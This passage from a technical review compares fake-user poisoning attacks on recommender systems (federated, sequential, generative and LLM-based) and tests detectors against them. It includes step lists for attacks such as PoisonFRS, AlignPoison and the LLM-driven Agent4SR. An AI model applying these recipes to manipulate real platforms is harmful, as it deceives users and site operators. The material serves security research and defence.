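$$\frac{\partial p_u}{\partial w}=(1-\alpha)\Big(\frac{\partial Q}{\partial w}\,p_u+Q\,\frac{\partial p_u}{\partial w}\Big)$$

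The attacker solves this by repeated substitution. This gradient includes each filler's effect on the target, unlike the factorisation gradients that hold the users' vectors constant. The attack then builds its accounts the same way the group's factorisation attack does.

The table shows HR@10, in per cent, with ten fillers per account.

| Data and targets | Attack size | No attack | Random | Average | Optimised |
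|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, all items | 1% | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| MovieLens 100K, all items | 5% | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.68 |
| MovieLens 100K, unpopular | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Amazon video, all items | 1% | 0.19 | 3.77 | 3.97 | 6.25 |
| Amazon video, all items | 5% | 0.19 | 26.92 | 27.75 | 29.66 |
| Amazon video, unpopular | 1% | 0.01 | 3.17 | 3.23 | 5.76 |

The rise of about 580 times reported in the paper's abstract comes from the last row. The average attack produced a rise of about 320 times in the same test, so optimising the fillers less than doubled the number of people reached. At 5% on Amazon video, optimising them added only 7%.

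The optimised attack's lead over the average attack is larger on short recommendation lists. With an attack size of 3% on MovieLens, it reached 13 times as many people as the average attack when lists had five items, and about twice as many when they had 20. Using more than ten fillers per account made the optimised attack weaker on MovieLens. Fang and his co-authors do not explain why, but it could be because each added filler takes a share of the random-walk steps leaving the account, so fewer go to the promoted item.

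Against matrix factorisation, these fake users lost their advantage on Amazon video, where at an attack size of 5% they brought the hit ratio to 58.5%, compared with 58.8% for the random attack. On MovieLens, they kept a small lead, 2.26% against 1.98%. UNAttack's fake users did better in a similar test on Chen and colleagues' Amazon data. At an attack size of 2%, they reached 32.6% of users of a neural recommender, while the random attack reached 6.5%. However, in the same experiments, the simple attacks on a factorisation model fell from about 8.7% to 1.3% when the number of fake users doubled. Chen and colleagues don't explain this drop, so their transfer results need some caution.

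### Federated recommenders

A federated recommender keeps each person's ratings or clicks on their own device, so the server never receives them. In each round of training, the server sends out the current item vectors. Each device adjusts them using its owner's data and sends back the changes, which the server combines, for instance by averaging.

In a federated system, an attacker can make a fake device send any numbers, including changes that no set of ratings could produce. On an ordinary site, he can submit only ratings or clicks, and the recommender's training determines how they change the target's vector. In the worked example with two groups of users, an attacker needed 38 fake users at (0.5, 0.5) to reach everyone. If he could set the target's vector to (4, 4) directly, he would reach everyone without choosing any fillers.

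Yin, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users*, present an attack of this kind called PoisonFRS. The attacker has no user data and sees only the item vectors that the server sends to every device. The attack works as follows:

1. Wait until training has run for a while (50 of 300 rounds in the experiments), then average all the item vectors.
2. Find the five items whose vectors have the smallest product with that average. Most items are unpopular, so Yin and colleagues assume that popular items look least like the average.
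3. Average the vectors of these five items and multiply the result by 10. This is the vector the target should have.
4. In every later round, send the difference between that vector and the target's current one.
5. Send updates for 59 filler items too, aimed at keeping their vectors where they were when the attack began.

On Yelp, PoisonFRS put the least-rated item in the top five for 73% of users with about seven fake devices among 14,575 genuine users, an attack size of 0.05%. The random, popular-item and bandwagon attacks all reached 0% at that size. At an attack size of 10%, the bandwagon attack reached 62% and PoisonFRS 81%.

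This is not a fair measure of what optimisation adds. The fake users in the simple attacks chose their items by rule and then trained honestly, so they never used their ability to send arbitrary updates. PoisonFRS also involves little optimisation, because the least-squares problem that gives its target vector is solved by taking an average. PoisonFRS still did far better than FedRecAttack, which optimises an attack loss using part of the genuine users' data and reached 20% in the same test.

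A fairer comparison would be with a crude rule that has the same access. Yin and colleagues tested a variation that comes close, in which they copied the vector of one item that looked popular, instead of averaging five, and multiplied it by 100. This reached a little under 60% of users, while the five-item version with the same scaling reached about 75%. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from writing a large vector directly into the model. Varying the number of fillers from 0 to 199 made almost no difference, although it matters a lot in other attacks. The experiments promoted only the item with the fewest ratings in each dataset, for which the server receives few genuine updates, so the results may not apply to better-known items.

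### Sequential recommenders

A sequential recommender predicts what a person will choose next from the order of their earlier choices. It may suggest sleeping bags to someone who has just bought a tent, but not to someone who bought the same tent two years ago. Many such models use a neural network to turn the sequence into a user vector, then score each item by the product of its vector and the user's. The attacker therefore has to choose the order of each fake user's clicks as well as the items.

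In *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) identify two weaknesses in earlier optimised attacks on sequential recommenders. First, the attack loss promotes the target item at the expense of items users want, which lowers the recommender's accuracy and may reveal the attack. Second, a surrogate model trained to favour the target tends to put it into the generated sequences repeatedly. The target then appears next to few other items, so the recommender learns to suggest it in few situations.

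Their attack, DDSP, trains the surrogate to score both the target and each person's real next choice highly. It then builds each fake sequence one item at a time from likely next items, favouring those that differ from the items already in the sequence. The attacker knows only the histories that some users have made public and can query the recommender. Zhao and colleagues report that DDSP promoted targets more effectively than existing attacks on two sequential recommenders and three datasets, and lowered accuracy the least. They say simple attacks usually perform poorly because fixed rules can't adapt to the model. A later experiment on generative recommenders, which compared an adapted version of DDSP with random histories, gives that view little support.

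### Generative recommenders and AlignPoison

A generative recommender gives each item a short code, called a semantic ID, based on the item's description or images, so that similar items have similar codes. A language model reads the codes of the items in a person's history and writes the code of the next item piece by piece. The system keeps several of the most probable codes and recommends the matching items, without scoring every item in the catalogue.

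In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) use a *conditional* attack on such a model, promoting the target only to people whose history ends with a particular *trigger* item. In one example, the trigger is a popular digital caliper and the target is an obscure metal hose clamp. For a customer who had just chosen the caliper, the clamp was outside the top 50 recommendations before the attack and first after it.

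The attacker can browse the catalogue, add fake histories to the training data, and see the recommender's top recommendations for any history he submits. He does not know the model's parameters, how it assigns the codes, how popular each item is overall or what genuine users have bought. He can't edit item descriptions. The experiments use *poisoning ratios* (the fake share of all training histories) of 0.5% and 1%. Each target comes from the least popular fifth of the catalogue and has its own trigger from the 20 most popular items.

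Every fake history ends with the trigger followed by the target. The attack chooses what comes before them, a *prefix* $Q$ of one or two items. Zhang, Duan and colleagues argue that a prefix is useful if genuine histories often contain it just before the trigger. The attacker can't see those histories, so he estimates this from the recommender's answers:

1. Query the recommender with items from the catalogue, and count how often each item appears in the results. This gives an estimate of its popularity.
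2. Build candidate prefixes from the items returned.
3. Query the recommender with each prefix and record the trigger's rank, $r(Q)$. Discard the prefix if the trigger does not appear.
4. Score the remaining prefixes by combining the two signals, and use the better ones more often.

The score and the probability of using a prefix are

$$U(Q)=\phi(r(Q))^{w_r}\;\mathrm{pop}(Q)^{w_p},\qquad \pi(Q)\propto e^{U(Q)/\alpha}$$

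where $\phi$ is larger when the trigger ranks higher, $\mathrm{pop}(Q)$ is the geometric mean of the items' estimated popularities, and the exponents set the weight of each signal. A small $\alpha$ concentrates the fake histories on the best prefixes, while a large one spreads them out. The method worked best at 0.5. The formula for $\pi$ is the exact solution to a problem that balances high scores against variety. But the score estimates only how common a prefix is before the trigger, not how much fake histories would change the recommendations that follow it. Any proof of optimality therefore stops short of the attack's actual success.

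The experiments compare AlignPoison's prefixes with prefixes made from random items, popular items, items that occurred together with the target, and items chosen by an adapted DDSP. All five attacks use the same trigger and target, so only the prefixes differ. The table shows the *lift* at ten recommendations, which is the rise in the target's hit rate, in percentage points, compared with the clean model on the same histories. Industrial and Office are Amazon product categories, and MicroLens is a set of short-video views.

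| Data | Ratio | Random | Popular | Co-occurring | DDSP | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 0.5% | 19.9 | 22.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 36.7 |
| Industrial | 1% | 43.3 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Office | 0.5% | 15.0 | 11.5 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 21.5 |
| Office | 1% | 33.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 11.9 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens | 0.5% | 11.3 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens | 1% | 9.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 23.0 |

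Every test history ends with a trigger, so these figures are not hit ratios over all users. If 2% of a shop's customers had just bought the trigger, a 36.7-point lift among them would amount to about 0.7 points across all customers.

Most of the effect comes from placing the trigger directly before the target, which requires no computation. At a 1% poisoning ratio on Industrial, random histories without a trigger produced a lift of 0.1 points. Inserting the trigger raised the lift to 43.3 points, and AlignPoison's prefixes added another 9. On Office at 1%, the prefixes added only 0.4 points, and random prefixes did slightly better on lists of three and five items. AlignPoison's advantage was clearest on MicroLens, where it more than doubled the lift of random prefixes at both ratios. When Zhang, Duan and colleagues replaced the language model with another of similar size, AlignPoison's lead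 at 0.5% fell from 11.9 points to 5.1.

Random prefixes were the strongest competitor in four of the six rows. DDSP beat them only on Industrial, by 0.6 points. The adaptation may have weakened DDSP, which was designed to produce whole sequences for another kind of model but supplied only a prefix here.

Popular prefixes did surprisingly badly, especially on Office. A separate test on Office at 0.5% suggests that popularity helps only when combined with the trigger's rank. On lists of three, choosing prefixes by popularity alone produced a lift of 4.8 points, less than half the lift from random prefixes. Choosing by the trigger's rank alone gave 11.2 points, only slightly better than random, and using both gave 16.6.

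The smaller differences may be noise. Zhang, Duan and colleagues report one random seed and no error bars, and some attacks became weaker when the number of fake histories doubled. All the popular and co-occurring scores on Industrial are multiples of one and a third percentage points, which would be expected if the test set contained only 75 histories. With so few histories, chance could easily move a score of 20% by four or five points. AlignPoison's larger leads would probably remain if the experiment were repeated, but its lead on Office at 1% might not.

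### Recommenders that read text

Some newer systems use a language model to read item descriptions as well as user histories, so attackers can alter an item's text as well as add fake users. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that the target item's hit ratio rose on three datasets as the share of fake users increased from 0.5% to 2%. But the hit ratio was already above zero without any fake users, because the model also responds to the item's text. A comparison of fake-user attacks on such a system therefore has to use the same item text in every attack.

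*VirusCascade* (2026) attacks recommenders in which language-model agents with written memories represent both users and items. Its ten baselines include some attacks that manipulate only behaviour and some that manipulate only text. Comparing these can show whether behaviour or text matters more, which is a separate question from whether computed clicks beat random ones.

### Patterns across recommenders

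In the sparser datasets, simple attacks tend to catch up with specialised ones as the number of fake users grows. The table compares the best simple attack (random, average, popular or bandwagon) with the specialised one. Results are in per cent, except for the generative recommender, where they are in percentage points of lift. The measures differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

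| Recommender and data | Smaller attack | Simple | Specialised | Larger attack | Simple | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood, Amazon video | 0.5% | 1.3 | 9.1 | 2% | 4.9 | 17.9 |
| Graph walk, Amazon video | 0.5% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5% | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| Federated, Yelp | 0.5% | 2 | 77 | 10% | 62 | 81 |
| Generative, Industrial | 0.5% | 22.7 | 36.7 | 1% | 43.3 | 52.4 |

Where simple attacks barely work, the advantage instead grows with the size of the attack. On MovieLens, the graph attack reached 1.4 times as many people as the best simple attack at 0.5% and 3.2 times as many at 5%. Both patterns fit the earlier example in which an item needs a certain score to enter a list. In sparse data, enough badly chosen accounts eventually raise the item to that score, but in dense data they may still leave it too far below to enter the list.

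No simple attack is the strongest on every kind of recommender. In tests by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, popular filler items worked well on LightGCN but badly on the generative model, where random ones were usually better.

The neighbourhood and graph experiments do not test against accounts filled with the most-rated items, which an attacker could find on any best-seller list. The federated experiments do not fully compare optimised attacks with simple rules that also send arbitrary updates. For generative recommenders, AlignPoison's experiments give every attack the same trigger and number of fake histories, but they measure success only among people who have just chosen the trigger. They therefore do not show whether computed histories would beat random ones at promoting an item to everyone.

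## How much must the attacker know?

Simple attacks need only facts that most sites display. Most optimised attacks need records of what individual users rated or clicked, plus a surrogate model that resembles the real recommender. An attacker who lacks these can instead use public data or the recommendations the site shows him. In published tests, optimised attacks with less knowledge usually lose some of their effect but still beat simple ones. However, these tests tend to give the attacker more knowledge than a real outsider would have.

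### What each attack needs

| Attack | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|
| Random | A list of items and, for star ratings, the overall mean and spread |
| Average | The mean rating of each filler item |
| Bandwagon | A few best-sellers |
| Segmented | A few items that one audience loves |
| Optimised, white-box | Individual users' ratings or clicks, and the recommender's design and settings |

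The average attack takes modest extra preparation. An attacker with 50 accounts that each rate 20 filler items needs at most 1,000 average ratings, and many shops show an item's average rating next to its name.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* that white-box attacks pose no severe threat in practice because outsiders can rarely get complete knowledge of a system. They see such attacks as a way to study the worst case. They consider grey-box attacks more dangerous, since an attacker can collect public reviews and ratings from a site such as Amazon and train a surrogate model on them.

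Researchers use the term "black-box" for attackers with very different amounts of knowledge. *IndirectAD* calls its attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the model, but he does have part of the training data. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) uses the term the same way. The attacker in AlignPoison has no user data and relies on the recommender's answers to his queries. Readers can therefore learn little from a black-box result about what an outsider could do unless the paper also states what data the attacker had.

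### Is the comparison fair?

When an optimised attack with all the data beats a random attack with none, both the data and the optimisation contribute to the gap. Separating their effects requires comparing the optimised attack with a simple rule that uses the same data. The co-rated rule of Chen and colleagues is close to such a rule. Without a model of the recommender, it achieved about half the gain of their optimised attack on MovieLens, so much of the apparent benefit of optimisation may come from having the data.

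The comparison still usefully shows someone defending a site what the best-informed attacker could do. But it overstates what an outsider would gain by switching from a simple attack to an optimised one, because the outsider would have to get the data first.

### Attacks with part of the data

Huang and colleagues tested their attack on MovieLens 1M with an attacker who knew only part of the data. In one test the attacker knew 30% of the ratings, and in the other, all the ratings of 30% of the users. The recommender still trained on the full dataset. The table shows HR@10, in per cent, for targets chosen from the whole catalogue at an attack size of 5%.

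| Attack | All data | 30% of ratings | 30% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Random | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Bandwagon | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| PGA | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

When the attacker could see only 30% of the ratings, the optimised attack reached about 56 people instead of 60. That was 1.3 times as many as the best simple attack reached, up from 1.2 times, because the bandwagon attack weakened more.

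The bandwagon attack's decline is odd, though, because this version chooses its fillers almost at random, so losing data should hardly have affected it. The results are averages over only five target films, so the decline may be due to chance. If so, two nearly identical attacks can differ by 0.2 percentage points, and the optimised attack's lead over the random attack is not much larger, at 0.23 points.

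Missing data is also less of a problem for an attacker on MovieLens, because its users have rated 166 films each on average. An attacker who sees only 30% of the ratings still has about 50 per person. In the Amazon music data that Fang and colleagues used, people have rated about ten items each, so 30% would be about three.

Fang and colleagues ran their own partial-knowledge test at an attack size of 3%. The attacker knew that the recommender used matrix factorisation but not how long its vectors were. They saw only the ratings closest to the target item, starting with those from people who had rated it, then ratings of the other items those people had rated, and so on up to a limit. The attack worked better when the attacker saw more ratings. Guessing the wrong vector length made little difference.

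On a site with public profiles, an outsider could collect data in this order by opening the target's reviews and then each reviewer's page, but a new product has no reviewers to start from. In the test, the attack beat SGLD, another optimised attack, but SGLD was the only comparison. The test therefore doesn't show whether an attacker with partial data would do better than one using the average attack.

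### Using fake users against a different model

An attack *transfers* if fake users designed using one model also work on another. This is plausible because both models learn from the same people's ratings. If horror fans give similar ratings to the same twenty films, most recommenders will place those fans close together, and a fake user who rates the films the same way will end up near them. Transfer can still fail if the attack fits the surrogate, the model used to design it, too closely.

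The transfer test by Huang and colleagues changed only the number of layers in the neural network. The attacker still knew the training data and the type of recommender, and reused the fake users from the white-box test. At an attack size of 5%, this mild change reduced the hit ratio of unpopular MovieLens 100K films from 2.06% to 1.41%, which was still four times that of the best competing attack. For films chosen from the whole catalogue, the hit ratio hardly changed.

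The paper reports that, on Last.fm, the optimised attack increased the hit ratio of ordinary artists by about 22.8 times its initial value, while the random attack increased it by 20 times. Both figures are large because the new network had recommended these artists to only 0.09% of users before the attack. With fewer fake users, the optimised attack was sometimes less effective than the random one.

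Results are mixed when the real system differs more from the attacker's surrogate. Tang and colleagues found that their fake users worked on all six recommenders they tried. But in the later comparison by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, fake users made with Huang and colleagues' method did worse than random ones on neural matrix factorisation. An attacker therefore can't assume that fake users that work on the surrogate will work on the real system.

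### Learning from the recommendations a site shows

A site's recommendations contain information about its model. If a shop suggests tripods to everyone who looks at a certain camera, the two must be related in its model. *Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) uses such recommendations to build a surrogate model without any user data or knowledge of the algorithm.

The attacker collects recommendations in one of two ways. On sites that list similar products on each item's page, the attacker opens an item, records the suggestions, opens one of them and repeats. On sites that base recommendations on a person's history, the attacker uses controlled accounts to rate random items and records what the site recommends to those accounts.

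The surrogate gives each item a vector. For an item $i$, a recommended item $j$ and an item $k$ that the site did not recommend, training minimises the sum of

$$\hat r_i\Big(-\log\sigma(s_{ij}-s_{ik})+w_{ij}\big[m+\log\tfrac{M}{\rho_{ij}}+d_{ij}^2-d_{ik}^2\big]_+\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between two items' vectors, $d$ is the distance between them, and $\sigma$ is the smooth step function from the attack on neighbourhood methods. The brackets $[\,]_+$ replace negative values with zero. The first term makes $j$ more similar to $i$ than $k$ is. The second makes $j$ closer to $i$ than $k$ is, by a margin that depends on $j$'s rank $\rho_{ij}$ in the site's list of suggestions. With $M$ = 5,000 items, the logarithm is 8.5 for the first suggestion and 6.2 for the tenth, so higher-ranked items have to be closer. The constant $m$ is a minimum margin, and $w_{ij}$ gives more weight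 to items that the surrogate still ranks too low. On sites with ratings, $\hat r_i$ is the account's rating of $i$ minus the midpoint of the scale, so a low rating pushes the recommended items away.

The attack then has three steps:

1. Move the item vectors so that the targets become similar to as many other items as possible, with a penalty for large movements.
2. Simulate a long walk between similar items before and after this change, and count how often each pair of items occurs together. The differences show which pairs need more joint clicks.
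3. Build fake users from these pairs. On a site that records clicks, each account gets ten pairs, separated by 30 popular items, for a total of 50 clicks.

The table shows the attack's results against a matrix factorisation model trained by alternating least squares. Each value is the average percentage of places in a ten-item list that go to the attacker's ten targets, so the values aren't comparable with ordinary hit ratios. In this study's average attack, the attacker chooses filler items according to how many interactions each has. With PGA and SGLD, the attacker knows the data and the algorithm.

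| Attack | MovieLens 100K, 1% | MovieLens 100K, 5% | Amazon music, 1% | Amazon music, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 3.85 | 0.94 | 8.65 |
| Average | 1.33 | 5.30 | 1.01 | 11.35 |
| Bandwagon | 1.52 | 12.42 | 1.25 | 20.01 |
| Reverse Attack | 2.62 | 25.42 | 4.30 | 35.85 |
| PGA | 4.82 | 30.58 | 7.61 | 46.35 |
| SGLD | 5.03 | 31.22 | 7.74 | 47.83 |

At an attack size of 5%, the attacker who had seen only recommendations got about twice as many places as the bandwagon attack and at least three quarters as many as SGLD. At 1%, the attacker got only slightly more than half as many as SGLD. The gap between Reverse Attack and the better of the two white-box attacks was also wider at 1% than at 5% on the study's two other factorisation models. Full knowledge therefore seems to matter most to an attacker with few accounts. The paper's introduction says that its attack outperforms the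 white-box ones, but these results don't support that for factorisation models.

This approach needs a large number of observations. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues trained each surrogate on 100,000 samples, each containing a list of 20 recommendations. On live sites, where they collected recommendations but did not attack, they kept to four requests a minute. At that rate, 100,000 requests would take about 17 days, although an attacker could spread them over several machines. In the experiments on stored data, the attacker rates items and records the resulting recommendations. As the paper describes it, each of these samples comes from a separate fake account, and the stated attack size doesn't include these accounts. An attacker could probably reuse them by changing their ratings, but even a few thousand would far outnumber the 48 or so accounts in a 5% attack on MovieLens 100K.

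The surrogate copies a site more accurately when the attacker has seen more of its catalogue. For lists of ten, it reproduced 97% of Airbnb's recommendations in Manhattan but only 74% of Amazon's. The researchers had collected about a quarter of the Manhattan listings and 0.014% of Amazon's catalogue. They tested the surrogate on items from the collected sample, so these figures may partly reflect memorisation. The researchers suggest that attackers would target one small category at a time, and report that 77% of Amazon's subcategories have fewer than 10,000 items. An attacker opening four pages a minute would need about 42 hours to view 10,000 items.

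AlignPoison also relies on observed recommendations, but it doesn't use a surrogate. It starts by querying the recommender with each catalogue item, so a catalogue of 10,000 items would need 10,000 queries for the first pass alone. An ordinary visitor to a shop can't submit an arbitrary history directly, and would have to create each one by clicking through items on an account.

### Trial and error, imitation and copied profiles

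PoisonRec (2020) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. The actions are clicks by fake users, and the reward depends on how often the site recommends the target afterwards. The program arranges the items in a binary tree, so choosing one of 10,000 items takes about 14 left-or-right decisions instead of one choice among 10,000.

The attacker needs no user data or model for this, but he does need regular feedback. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues object that he would have to know how often the site recommended certain items over a given period, which outsiders rarely do. The clicks also have no effect until the recommender learns from them, so if a site retrains every night, 200 attempts would take 200 nights. In a simulation, the researcher can delete the fake users after each attempt, but on a real site their clicks may stay in the training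 data and affect later attempts.

AUSH (2020) uses a real person's profile as a template for a fake one. It trains two neural networks against each other, one that produces fake ratings and one that tries to tell them from real ones, so the finished profiles should look like those of ordinary users. Because the method learns from existing profiles, the attacker does not need to know how the recommender works, query it or retrain it. The method still requires data on real users, and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues point out that real profiles are hard to obtain and that using them raises privacy concerns.

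CopyAttack (2021) takes its profiles from another service, such as a second film site, and uses reinforcement learning to develop the attack there before moving it to the target. The profiles are realistic because they belong to real people. But the attack works only if the two services overlap, and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues doubt that an attacker could ensure this. O'Mahony and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2004, copying whole profiles from the site under attack.

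*Reverse Attack* does not test any of these three methods, so its results don't show whether these methods would beat the bandwagon attack with the same number of accounts. Nor do the results show whether trial and error or collecting recommendations is the better use of an attacker's effort.

### Language models as attackers

A language model can supply some of the missing knowledge because it has read a great deal about films, products and the people who like them. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, use one to play each fake user. Their method, Agent4SR, starts from little more than the target's title and category:

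1. The language model describes the target and invents a person who would want it. In the paper's example, the target is a large curved monitor, and the description covers the person's age, job, interests and reviewing habits.
2. A second prompt asks whether this person would really like the target. If the answer is no, the model writes a new description.
3. The model picks a varied set of people from the candidates.
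4. Each of them rates and reviews other items, guided by a record of their recent actions and of similar items they have rated.
5. Some reviews of other items mention the target's features, so that a recommender that reads reviews will associate those items with it.

The method works without rating data, feedback or a model of the recommender. This makes it closer to the segmented attack than to the optimised ones, except that the knowledge of which items go together, such as horror films, comes from a language model instead of a person. Gu and colleagues report that it beat existing low-knowledge attacks on several datasets and types of recommender, including some that use only ratings. This suggests that general knowledge can produce better fillers than a fixed rule, but not that it can replace users' actual records.

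Tests on well-known public datasets could also overstate how effective such an attacker would be. A language model may have been trained on the data or discussions of it, and its training data will include more about famous films than about a new brand of hose clamp.

### What an outsider could find out

An outsider can easily get item names, average ratings and best-seller lists, which are enough for any of the simple attacks. Reviews on sites such as Amazon and Yelp are public, so an outsider can also collect many individual ratings there. Huang and colleagues use this to justify giving their attacker the full table of ratings.

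But a site may train its recommender on clicks, views or purchases, which outsiders can't see. People review only some of what they buy, and those who write reviews may have different tastes from those who don't. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues tested an attacker who trains his surrogate on reviews while the real system learns from clicks. In their partial-data tests, the attacker always saw a sample of the same records the recommender used.

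Published datasets also go out of date. *IndirectAD* argues that an attacker can obtain part of the training data because companies such as Amazon and Steam have made some of it public. One widely used set of Amazon reviews, which Zhang, Yuan and colleagues used, ends in July 2014. A surrogate trained on it has no vector for any product launched since then, whether that product is the target or a best-seller that might make a good filler. An attacker could still use the data to learn which kinds of products appeal to the same people.

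The least realistic assumption is that the attacker knows the exact model. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* notes that real recommenders may combine several models and change often, which makes accurate details hard to get. *Spattack* (2025), a study of attacks on federated recommenders, criticises earlier attacks for assuming access to complete interaction histories, which are often private or spread across many devices.

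An outsider also cannot easily measure whether an attack has worked. The hit ratio is calculated from genuine users' recommendation lists, but an outsider sees only the lists shown to their own accounts and the suggestions on public pages. They could get a rough estimate by creating extra accounts that behave like the intended audience and checking what the site recommends to them, but only if those accounts resemble the real audience.

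An optimised attack is most realistic on a site with public ratings and lists of similar items on every product page, particularly in a small category that the attacker can cover completely. It is much harder on a video or music service that keeps viewing or listening records private and bases its recommendations on each account's history. There, the attacker has to build an account history for every recommendation list he wants to see. A bandwagon attack needs only the published charts.

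## Can platforms detect the fake users or limit their effect?

Platforms can partly do both. In published tests, detectors catch nearly all the fake users from simple attacks and most of those from one strong optimised attack. They also flag genuine users by mistake, which is a serious problem on a large site, where almost everyone is genuine. Other defences leave the fake users in the data and change how the recommender trains, so that false ratings affect it less. One of these has a mathematical guarantee that holds for any kind of fake data, but it covers only small attacks and doesn't stop an attacker from promoting an item.

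### What rating statistics reveal

Most detectors in this research look for accounts whose ratings differ statistically from those of genuine users. A common measure is the *rating deviation from mean agreement*:

$$\mathrm{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i\in I_u}\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{c_i}$$

where $I_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ has rated, $\bar r_i$ is item $i$'s mean rating and $c_i$ is its number of ratings. The measure rises when a user disagrees with the average, especially about obscure items. Disagreeing by one point about a film with 300 ratings adds 0.003 to the sum, while the same disagreement about a film with three ratings adds 0.33.

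In the table of five users near the start, the genuine users' values range from 0.05 for Ana to 0.30 for Dev, calculated with means and counts from before the attack. The fake user has a value of 0.44 in the average attack and 0.63 in the random attack. Both fake users stand out because they give film T a 5, while its two genuine ratings are 2 and 1. In the random attack, the fake user's ratings for the filler films also differ from those films' averages.

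In a real attack, the target is only one of perhaps 30 ratings, so the fillers matter more. Random fillers include many more obscure films than genuine users rate, and each has a large weight in the formula.

Huang and colleagues combined this measure with four others. The first two are variants of the same formula. One gives obscure items even more weight, and the other does not divide by the number of ratings, so it also rises with profile length. The third is the average squared distance from the item means. The fourth is the gap between a user's top ratings and the average of their other ratings. This gap is exactly 2 for both Ana and the average attack's fake user, so a platform could not tell them apart using it alone.

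A site can also compare accounts with one another. Bandwagon accounts all give top ratings to the same few best-sellers, and accounts with random ratings resemble almost no other account.

The five rating measures cannot identify fake users on a site that records only clicks, because every recorded value is the same and so every deviation is zero. Huang and colleagues left their Last.fm data out of the detection test for this reason. A detector for such a site would need other evidence, such as which items an account chose.

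### How many fake users the detectors caught

Huang and colleagues' detector works in two stages. The first feeds the five measures into a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups of examples, to pick out suspicious accounts. The second tries to clear genuine users who were wrongly flagged. It counts how many suspicious accounts gave each item the top rating, and treats any item with more than four such ratings as a target. Accounts that gave a target the top rating stay flagged, and the rest are cleared.

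The table shows the results on MovieLens 100K, in per cent. The hit ratio without an attack was 0.25%.

| Attack | Fake users missed, 0.5% attack | Fake users missed, 5% attack | Genuine users flagged, 5% attack | HR@10 before removal, 5% attack | HR@10 after removal, 5% attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Bandwagon | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| PGA | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
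| Huang and colleagues | 38.0 | 23.4 | 12.9 | 1.51 | 0.67 |

According to the paper's summary, the detector missed about 30% of the fake users created by the paper's own attack. PGA is also an optimised attack, but the detector missed no more than 6% of its fake users at any attack size, so optimisation does not by itself make fake users hard to detect.

The second stage worked well against the simple attacks but hardly helped against Huang and colleagues' attack. For the random attack, the first stage flagged about ten genuine users, and the second cleared nearly all of them. For the optimised attack, the first stage flagged about 133. A popular film can easily receive five top ratings within a group that large, so the second stage probably misidentified many popular films as targets and left their fans flagged.

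At an attack size of 5%, removing the flagged accounts eliminated about two thirds of the optimised attack's gain, but the target still reached 2.7 times as many people as before the attack. At 0.5% and 1%, the optimised attack did no better than the simple ones after removal. Almost none of the simple attacks' fake users remained, yet their hit ratios ranged from 0.19% to 0.37% across the four attack sizes, which gives a rough idea of the noise in these figures. The optimised attack's 0.67% is well above that range.

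Fang and colleagues ran a similar test on matrix factorisation, with six measures and no second stage. They again compared their attack only with PGA and SGLD. The table shows HR@10 on Yelp, in per cent, before and after the site removes the flagged accounts.

| Attack | 0.5%, before | 0.5%, after | 5%, before | 5%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGA | 16.23 | 0.62 | 64.42 | 40.81 |
| SGLD | 17.57 | 2.78 | 64.31 | 42.23 |
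| Fang and colleagues, 400 random users | 16.47 | 2.65 | 65.32 | 42.69 |
| Fang and colleagues, 400 influential users | 22.62 | 4.74 | 68.13 | 45.01 |

At the smaller attack size, detection greatly increased the relative advantage of the optimised fillers. Fang and colleagues' main attack reached 1.4 times as many people as PGA before the users flagged as fake were removed, and nearly eight times as many afterwards.

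Most of this change seems to come from the filler ratings rather than the choice of filler items. The version of the attack aimed at 400 random users did about as well as PGA before removal, but reached four times as many people as PGA afterwards. It draws each filler item's rating from the distribution of that item's ratings, whereas PGA's computed ratings look unusual.

At an attack size of 5%, removing the flagged accounts cut the hit ratio by only about a third, to 45%. The same attack achieved a similar hit ratio with a fifth as many accounts and no detector. A detector that removes most of the fake users in a large attack can therefore leave enough of them to do serious damage.

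### Were these fair tests of detection?

The tests were too easy in one respect. Each detector trained on fake users from the same attack it was tested on, and these made up half of its training examples, whereas a site facing a new attack has no labelled examples of it.

Zhang and colleagues tested two detectors trained only on random attacks. One of them, GraphRfi, looks for fake users in the network linking users and items. They describe both detectors as robust against random attacks, but GraphRfi made almost no difference to the random attack on their three matrix factorisation models. On Gowalla, for example, the targets' average hit ratio was 0.148% without GraphRfi and 0.159% with it. GraphRfi did better on LightGCN, where it cut the random attack's hit ratio from 0.234% to 0.099%, but it did not weaken the bandwagon attack on that model.

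The other detector uses a large language model and needs item descriptions, so Zhang and colleagues could test it only on the news data. There it cut the bandwagon attack's hit ratio from 0.169% to 0.083%.

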